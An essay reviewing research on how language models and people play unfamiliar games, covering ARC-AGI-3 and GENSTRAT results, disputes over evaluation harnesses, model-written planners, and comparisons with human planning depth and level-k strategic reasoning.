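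ARC-AGI-3 games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and come with no instructions. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses from a handful of actions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning.

A test can also generate new rules. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a number into a complete card game with its own rulebook, so an evaluator can generate new games if models may have seen the old ones.

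### Low scores in early 2026

Ying and colleagues compared seven models with 106 people on their 100 games, adapted from popular titles on the Apple App Store and the computer-game shop Steam. Each person played a game for two minutes. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game every second while they chose their next key presses. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games and took at least twelve times as long as people.

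The best overall score was 8.5% of the median person's, but Ying and colleagues used an averaging method that gives very low scores a lot of weight. A model that reached 25% of the human score on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would get about 8.5% by their method and 17% by an ordinary average. The real results were roughly similar, with models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reaching 10–30% of the human level on the others. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked.

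Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were lower still, and the leading model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level, with four times the human number of actions, would earn about 0.4%. The launch scores could therefore come from models that slowly solved some introductory levels and little else.

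The human standard is also high. The foundation included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it solved every level. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from two models that scored below 0.5% in the spring. The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule they could plan with. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw within six steps that one action turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. Knowledge of existing games also hurt both models, because they mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

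### The case for new architectures

Togelius and colleagues concluded from failures like this that when a language model meets a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure". Their proposed test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, is to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store after only as much practice as a person would need.

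Some researchers think current methods are poorly suited to unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning needs too much practice. One such program may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually grasp new mechanics in under ten hours. Tree search needs a fast simulator, which most video games lack. Language models learn from text rather than from sequences of game positions and actions, and NYU Tandon School of Engineering reports that the models' successes often depend on software written for one particular game. For these reasons, the researchers expect that general game playing will need new architectures.

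In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius points out the paradox that language models can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. However, a model that can write a game's rules as code has a way to start planning in that game.

### Scores by the end of the year

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, harness that keeps reasoning |
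|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score.

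With the harness that keeps its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even after the models learned to solve the games. Astra's 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13.

These results refute the claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at an unfamiliar game. They don't meet the test that Togelius and colleagues proposed, because ARC-AGI-3 games are much smaller than most commercial ones and don't require quick reactions. It's also unclear whether new architectures were necessary, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works.

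Astra kept track of each game in its own compact shorthand, and these notes offer some evidence about its method. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Other notes listed the coordinates of the control for each operation, or recorded the turn, the player's position and the direction it faced.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra's notes support the view that explicit symbols help, but they are weaker support for the view that people have to build the symbols in, because Astra came up with this notation while playing.

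### Memory in the harness

The gap between Astra's two scores relates to an earlier dispute over the benchmark's official harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to this harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

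According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that identical settings make comparisons between companies fair. The foundation also had reason to distrust special harnesses. One that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its own harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

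This kind of memory is not a dedicated module, since it doesn't predict or compare moves, and OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent. It works roughly like DRC's memory in Sokoban, carrying earlier work forward so that the network doesn't have to start again at each move. Astra scored 96.7% with this memory even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. At that setting the model has little reasoning to carry forward, so much of the benefit may come from a better record of the game itself.

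Some harnesses go further and prescribe how the model should play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write the game's mechanics as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. People designed this procedure for discovering rules and planning, so it is a dedicated module, even though the model writes the program and makes the plans.

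The Schema scores are hard to compare with Astra's. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the others, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same system, covers only the public ones because the foundation doesn't release the rest for general academic use.

### Planners that models write

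ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness with a sandbox where it could run its own code. Astra wrote tools for each game, including simulators, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added one program for combat and another for moving patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened.

Astra scored 99.9% in a harness without this sandbox, so it could evidently play these games well without writing a search program. However, a developer's interface may give a model tools that testers can't see. It is also unclear how far the instructions in the sandbox harness encouraged Astra to write planners.

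A planner that the model writes isn't a dedicated module in the sense used here, because people didn't design it. But while the planner runs, the network isn't doing all the planning itself. Its use therefore supports the idea that a general network can acquire a planner without help, but not that the network never needs one.

Weaker models can also benefit from keeping notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on a freely available model that ran offline on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Unlike Astra's standard run, it used a harness built for the benchmark.

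Code may be better than a small network for storing what a model has learned about a new game. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games, with the test levels removed. Python players written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97–100% of attempts at new levels. When a model had to set the 57,000 weights of a fixed network by hand, the best result was 56%. Training the same network on the levels shown to the models gave at most 11%, but this comparison is unfair to training because only the language models had access to the rules.

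Writing a simulator is also cheap. All the experiments in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, including its Connect Four matches, cost about $2 in total. Games with hidden information need an additional function. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that generates complete histories consistent with what a player has seen. Lehrach and colleagues likewise have the model write code that estimates the hidden state.

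In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, people supplied the outline of Monte Carlo tree search, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the parts that choose which line of play to explore, update its value and pick the final move. The model also wrote separate code to evaluate positions in each of 50 training games. Tournament results determined which versions were kept.

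The researchers then compared the new searches with 15 existing ones on 19 games left out of the process and 360 games generated from written rules. The new searches ranked above AlphaZero's formula in 62% of the first group and 70% of the second. The advantage disappeared when a trained neural network evaluated the positions. Specialist programs were also far stronger. In chess, the new search scored at most 7% against them, even at their easiest setting. A general search can improve on the position evaluations it is given, but it needs another source for them.

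In Leduc poker, the model's play became easier to exploit when its code tried to infer hidden cards from an opponent's actions. A perfect opponent's average gain rose from 0.91 to 1.21. An opponent who knows about these inferences can choose actions that make them wrong.

### Unfamiliar games with an opponent

ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests strategic reasoning. Its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. Some contain guards or patrols, but most have no opponent who reasons about the player. High scores are therefore evidence that a system can discover rules and plan, but not that it can predict what other people will do.

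GENSTRAT's games do have a reasoning opponent. They are two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. The generator varies the deck, the betting order, the auctions, the chances to look at cards and the conditions for moving between phases. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck and may pay to look at one of the opponent's cards between betting rounds. Pairs of jacks score extra, and kings lose points.

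Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games from 2,000 that passed automatic checks for balance and playability. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches. As in Game Arena's poker matches, the models played each deal twice, swapping seats. They received the rules and a list of legal actions, but no equilibrium solver.

| Model | Strength, chips per game |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 |
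| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 |

The difference between two players' strengths is the expected gap between their winnings. Astra should finish about 3.3 chips ahead of Llama, winning 1.6 chips while Llama loses as many. The order of the top four is uncertain. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models grew to 5.6 chips, partly because the stakes were higher. Models differed most where the best action depended on what would happen later in the deal.

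Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, Astra chose an action that did as well as any other against equilibrium play.

This is strong evidence that language models can play small, unfamiliar hidden-information games without a dedicated module, but a player who breaks even can still be easy to exploit. In Ann and Ben's game, Ann earns the same whether or not she ever bluffs when Ben plays his equilibrium strategy, but if she never bluffs, Ben could notice and fold to every bet. The strongest models were similarly predictable, almost always giving the same answer in the same situation instead of randomising. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this, assuming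 the models' other moves follow the equilibrium.

The skill also carried over to other games. The researchers used the same engine to build three more card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Strength in the betting games predicted strength across these six with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.90 after they controlled for scores on a popular chatbot leaderboard, so general ability explains only part of it, though with ten models the margin of error is wide. In Game Arena, by contrast, chess and poker rankings were almost unrelated. GENSTRAT's models span a wider range of ability and its games all share an engine, both of which would raise the correlation.

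Predicting the opponent contributed less to the results. Models tended to win more when they wrote more about their private cards or later phases, in games where these mattered, but not when they wrote more about the opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against fixed programs. In the five games where the researchers could calculate the best response, leading models exploited the opponent's strategy almost perfectly when they could read it. When the strategy was hidden, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst response to the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71%.

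These models could therefore work out how to respond to an opponent they understood, unlike the smaller models that Sobotka and colleagues limited to one-letter answers. GENSTRAT couldn't test whether they would learn to understand an opponent over time, because every match was a single deal and the models kept no memory of earlier matches.

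## Comparisons with human strategic play

GENSTRAT's results show how well language models choose in unfamiliar games, but not how they arrive at their choices. Psychologists have long studied how people make such choices. They estimate how many moves ahead a person looks in a board game, and how many steps of reasoning about other players a person uses in a simpler game. Researchers have recently applied both measures to language models.

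### How far ahead people look

Researchers can't observe a person's search directly, so they have to infer it from the person's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied people playing four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns until one has four in a line. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

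The researchers wrote a program that plays like a fallible person. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It then extends the most promising line of play, drops lines that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. For each person, the researchers adjusted the program's settings until its choices matched that person's as closely as possible. They measured planning depth as the length of the line of best play in the fitted program's search tree.

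The fitted program predicted about 41% of the moves the researchers had held back. It also predicted, more loosely, how long people thought and where they looked. Observers who knew the game could tell its play from a person's only 55% of the time.

The best-fitting planning depth was four to six plies, and it grew with practice. Over five sessions, 30 people gained about a quarter of a ply of depth per session and 90 rating points in total. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also grew among 1,000 users of a mobile version over their first 100 games.

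The increase in planning depth with practice is more certain than the depth itself. Participants described their planning as shallower than the estimate, and the program plans the later moves in a line only loosely. It also tends to keep searching after its choice is settled. A version that stops once more search is unlikely to change the move gives lower depths but still shows the increase.

People look fewer moves ahead in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, including some in which completing a line loses. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, each game only once. The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with two programs. The first looks one move ahead and scores each option by how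 much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. The second looks about five moves ahead and scores positions with a more sophisticated method.

The one-step program typically gave about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper program to the move a person made, and it best explained people's moves in 37 of 41 games. Late in a game, the deeper versions did about as well, perhaps because fewer moves remained to consider. The one-step program also matched the guesses people made, before playing a game, about whether it would be fair, as if each person had imagined about six quick games. But all these games belong to a familiar family, and Collins and colleagues leave open how people approach more complex or stranger ones.

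### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same four-in-a-row game. They chose it partly because it is less likely than chess to appear in the models' training data. After a tournament among 27 models, they studied the 14 whose full chains of thought they could read. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 of these chains of thought into search trees of the moves and replies each model considered. A person did the same for 140 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on the tree's maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

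The greatest depth in a text averaged 1.78 plies across the models, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 by model. A typical model therefore considered its own move and often the opponent's reply, but rarely its own move after that. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers controlled for this, they detected no effect of looking deeper on winning.

They then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. They compared minimax, applied to the whole tree, with a myopic rule that scores only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted the choices better for every model they could fit. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The researchers also tried a rule with an adjustable weight on deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. By contrast,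 van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a program that searches predicts people's moves better than one that doesn't.

The myopic rule counts the opponent's threats on the board, so it can detect three in a row without simulating the moves that lead to a loss. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the chain of thought and had three models choose again based on what was left, because a good fit doesn't prove that the models' written reasoning had no effect on their choices.

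| Text removed | Turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final statement of the choice | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final statement and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the move itself put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs about later moves also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the longest discussion of a rejected move, along with the final statement, changed the choice at most 1.2% of the time. The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, but the passages about later moves have almost no additional effect when the rest of the reasoning is present. The deeper analysis may still have influenced the choice, because a paragraph that calls a move strong could count as shallow even if the model reached that conclusion by looking further ahead. Putting the paragraph back would then restore the conclusion.

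The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they read the models' planning depth from text, while the human figure comes from a fitted program. People's accounts of their planning were also shallower than the program's estimate. A network can also compute things it doesn't write. Leela's network represents future moves without writing anything, and Sobotka and colleagues used probes to find beliefs about opponents that the models left out of their answers.

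The models are also old. All date from 2025 or earlier, and the analysis left out most of the strongest models of that time because their makers released only summaries of the reasoning. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro usually predicted lines in chess puzzles without mistakes, which would be hard to do by looking only one move ahead. Practised players may also be the wrong comparison. If the models had seen little four-in-a-row, it would be fairer to compare them with first-time players, who also look about one step ahead.

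Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the myopia. A model may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, which tree search does reliably, so a dedicated module would help. Or it may have learned to give little weight to its own predictions about distant positions, in which case an accurate simulator would help more than a search procedure.

### Steps of reasoning about other players

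Researchers measure reasoning about others with games such as one in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. In level-k theory, a player's level is the number of steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level chooses the best response to opponents one level below. The guess at level k is therefore 50 × (2/3)^k, or about 33 at level 1 and 22 at level 2.

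*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) places people typically at level 1 or 2, even with plenty of time and something to write with. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, in which first guesses clustered near 37, and a later comparison in which language models guessed about 18. These guesses correspond to roughly 0.7 and 2.5 steps under the formula.

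More steps of reasoning don't necessarily make a better player. When players try to guess two-thirds of the average and the others average 37, the winning number is about 25, and a model that guesses 18 has reasoned too many steps ahead. The best guess is one step beyond the group's reasoning, so playing well requires knowing how the group plays as well as being able to iterate.

A choice can also fit several levels of reasoning. In a game with only two actions, players at levels 2 and 4 may well pick the same one. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses games designed so that each level leads to a different action.

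### Networks that predict people's choices

Researchers have also trained networks to predict what people choose when they see a payoff table. This work tests whether a network can learn the pattern of strategic reasoning from examples or needs it built in, although the networks don't play to win.

*Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) introduced the neural network GameNet. Its first layers predict human play from the two players' payoffs. Further layers, based on level-k reasoning, can then respond to the other player's likely actions. These layers are a dedicated module, but GameNet predicted best when they did no iterated reasoning. It still beat the leading model of the time, which relied on features written by experts. Either people seldom reason in steps, or GameNet's first layers had learned to imitate people who do.

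A decade later, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the second explanation was possible. They specified weights that make GameNet's first layers predict that the opponent will go for the largest available payoff, and then respond to that prediction. They also built a network, ElementaryNet, that provably can't reason this way.

In the proof, a model of a player is "weakly non-strategic", or non-strategic for short, if it can't be written as a quantal best response to any dominance-responsive model of the opponent. A quantal best response picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so better actions are more likely, and λ sets how much more. A model of the opponent is dominance-responsive if there is some margin such that the model makes an action the most likely whenever that action beats every other by more than the margin, whatever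 the other player does.

In the game below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |

Right is better for the column player in both rows. A row player who notices this expects Right and picks Bottom, which gets 2 instead of 0. This reasoning uses the column player's payoffs to predict Right and the row player's own payoffs to choose Bottom. ElementaryNet prevents it by merging the two payoffs in each cell into one number before any other processing. If that number is their sum, every cell in this game contains 8 and the network can't distinguish Top from Bottom. If it is the row player's payoff alone, the network has no information about the column player's payoffs. D'Eon and colleagues point out that any network that merges payoffs this way either ignores the opponent's payoffs or sometimes plays actions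 that are much worse for itself whatever the opponent does.

This definition is stricter than everyday usage. A level-1 player who expects the opponent to choose at random counts as non-strategic, because that player never needs to look at the opponent's payoffs. In this game, that player would pick Top, which averages 4 compared with 2.5 for Bottom, and would get nothing against a sensible opponent.

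D'Eon and colleagues tested the networks on 26,553 choices that people had made in 366 games. ElementaryNet alone predicted these choices very poorly, worse than a level-k model with two adjustable parameters. When the researchers added explicit higher-level players who respond to ElementaryNet's predictions, the combined model predicted as well as GameNet, so some of the people must have been reasoning about each other. They were probably a minority, since the fitted models put more than 70% of their weight on level-0 players. However, these level-0 players followed much richer rules than choosing at random.

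In a 2025 version of the paper, d'Eon and colleagues also found that explicitly modeling higher-level players improved GameNet itself, contrary to the 2016 result. GameNet's first layers could in principle have learned that reasoning, but a component designed for it worked better with this amount of data.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. A neural network with no game theory in its design predicted these choices better than the leading theories. The paper scores each theory by the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that it achieved. Equilibrium play scored 24%, and a level-1 model that allowed for errors and dislike of risk scored 82%. A level-2 model whose error rates varied from game to game scored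 96%, and letting the number of reasoning steps vary as well raised this to only 97%.

People's choices look like roughly two steps of reasoning in almost every game, with more mistakes in complicated games. Complexity seemed to interfere more with finding one's own best response than with guessing what the other player would do. Zhu and colleagues used only games with at least one equilibrium that needs no randomising, so their data provide little evidence about bluffing.

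The results from the two datasets resemble the maze results of Guez and colleagues, where built-in structure helped only early on. Zhu and colleagues' dataset had three and a half times as many choices and more than six times as many games as the other. But its tables were also smaller than many in the other dataset, so a fair test would train both designs on growing shares of the same data.

### Learning one opponent's habits

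Most of these experiments involve a single choice, or a series of choices with no feedback. A player who faces the same opponent over many rounds can learn that opponent's habits, but GENSTRAT's single deals couldn't test this kind of learning.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others tracked the opponent's habits and countered them. A player who chose at random would win a third of the rounds, so only a player who spotted the pattern could consistently do better.

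The leading models, from 2025, won more often than people and could beat more complex programs. They had no added tools or planning software. This is direct evidence that a general network can learn to read an opponent at least as well as an ordinary person in a game that requires almost no planning. However, if the models could reread every earlier round, better memory may explain part of their lead.

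To find out what the players were doing differently, the researchers had a language model write and revise short programs that predicted each player's next choice. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both tracked which moves had worked well and what the opponent was likely to do, but Gemini's contained a more detailed model of the opponent. Wang and colleagues caution that such programs describe behaviour and may not match the mechanism that produces it. All of the researchers worked for Google, Gemini's developer, during the study.

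Smaller and older models may not adapt at all. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round game where four players decide how much to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People start by giving about half of what they have and then cut back as they see others give less. Models of every size kept their contributions flat or raised them, and didn't cut back even when told it was the last round.

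Coordinating with another player is a different problem from beating one. Teo cites an experiment in which a capable model did well at the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where self-interested play brings short-run gains, but failed at Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

Language models released around the same time planned less far ahead than practised players in four-in-a-row, but predicted opponents' moves better than people did in rock-paper-scissors. A single score for "strategic ability relative to humans" would hide both differences.

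### Whether people have a dedicated module

The brain's closest equivalent to a dedicated module would be a part that evolved for planning or for reasoning about other people and does little else. If people had such a part, designers might take that as a reason to build a similar one for neural networks.

In 2009, Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel published brain scans of people playing a version of the guessing game. Players who reasoned further about the other players had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is also active when people think about what others believe. *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making* extends this work to repeated two-player games and, as its title indicates, links brain response to both the game's strategic complexity and general cognitive skill.

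Brain scans, like probes in a neural network, can't show that reasoning depends on the activity they detect. Studying people with brain injuries is closer to ablation. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used four-in-a-row to study planning in people with damage low in the prefrontal cortex. A region that planning depends on may still not be dedicated to planning. Researchers also link this region to judging how rewarding an option is, which people do in nearly every decision.

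Research on expertise suggests that human strategic skill depends on learning. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that a chess master who had seen a position for a few seconds could rebuild it far better than a beginner, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* summarises their explanation, which is that masters have memorised many typical groups of three or four pieces, along with the moves that go with them.

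Gobet and Waters note in *Searching for answers* (2023), a comment on the four-in-a-row study, that psychologists still argue about whether expertise comes mostly from these patterns or from deeper search. Patterns may make search faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were better at rebuilding the features that matter in four-in-a-row. They suggest that sharper recognition lets a player judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. A policy network helps a tree search in much the same way.

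Finding a specialised region in an adult brain wouldn't show whether it was innate. Training produced attention heads in Leela's network that specialise in how knights, bishops or rooks move, without anyone assigning those roles, and practice could shape parts of a brain in a similar way.

### Practice and what it implies

People improve with very little practice. Participants in the four-in-a-row study gained their 90 points in about 100 games, while Ataraxos trained on 163 million games of Stratego.

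The gap shrinks or reverses if earlier experience isn't counted. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median successful person on ARC-AGI-3, but it had trained on far more text than anyone could read. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, along with whatever evolution supplied. In the laboratory, people judged four-in-a-row positions about as well in the first session as in the last, so they apparently already knew roughly which patterns matter. A single count of games can't measure both the model's training and what people bring to the game.

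These differences are the main reason that a module in the brain wouldn't prove that machines need one. A brain has to learn from a few decades of experience, on little energy, with slow cells and a structure inherited from animals that played no games. Under those limits, a built-in module could help a great deal, even if enough training would have produced the same skill without it. A network that can play 163 million games doesn't face the same limits. Conversely, if people turned out to learn all their strategic reasoning with general-purpose machinery, that would show that some general learner can do it, but not necessarily that a transformer can, because brains and transformers differ in so many ways.
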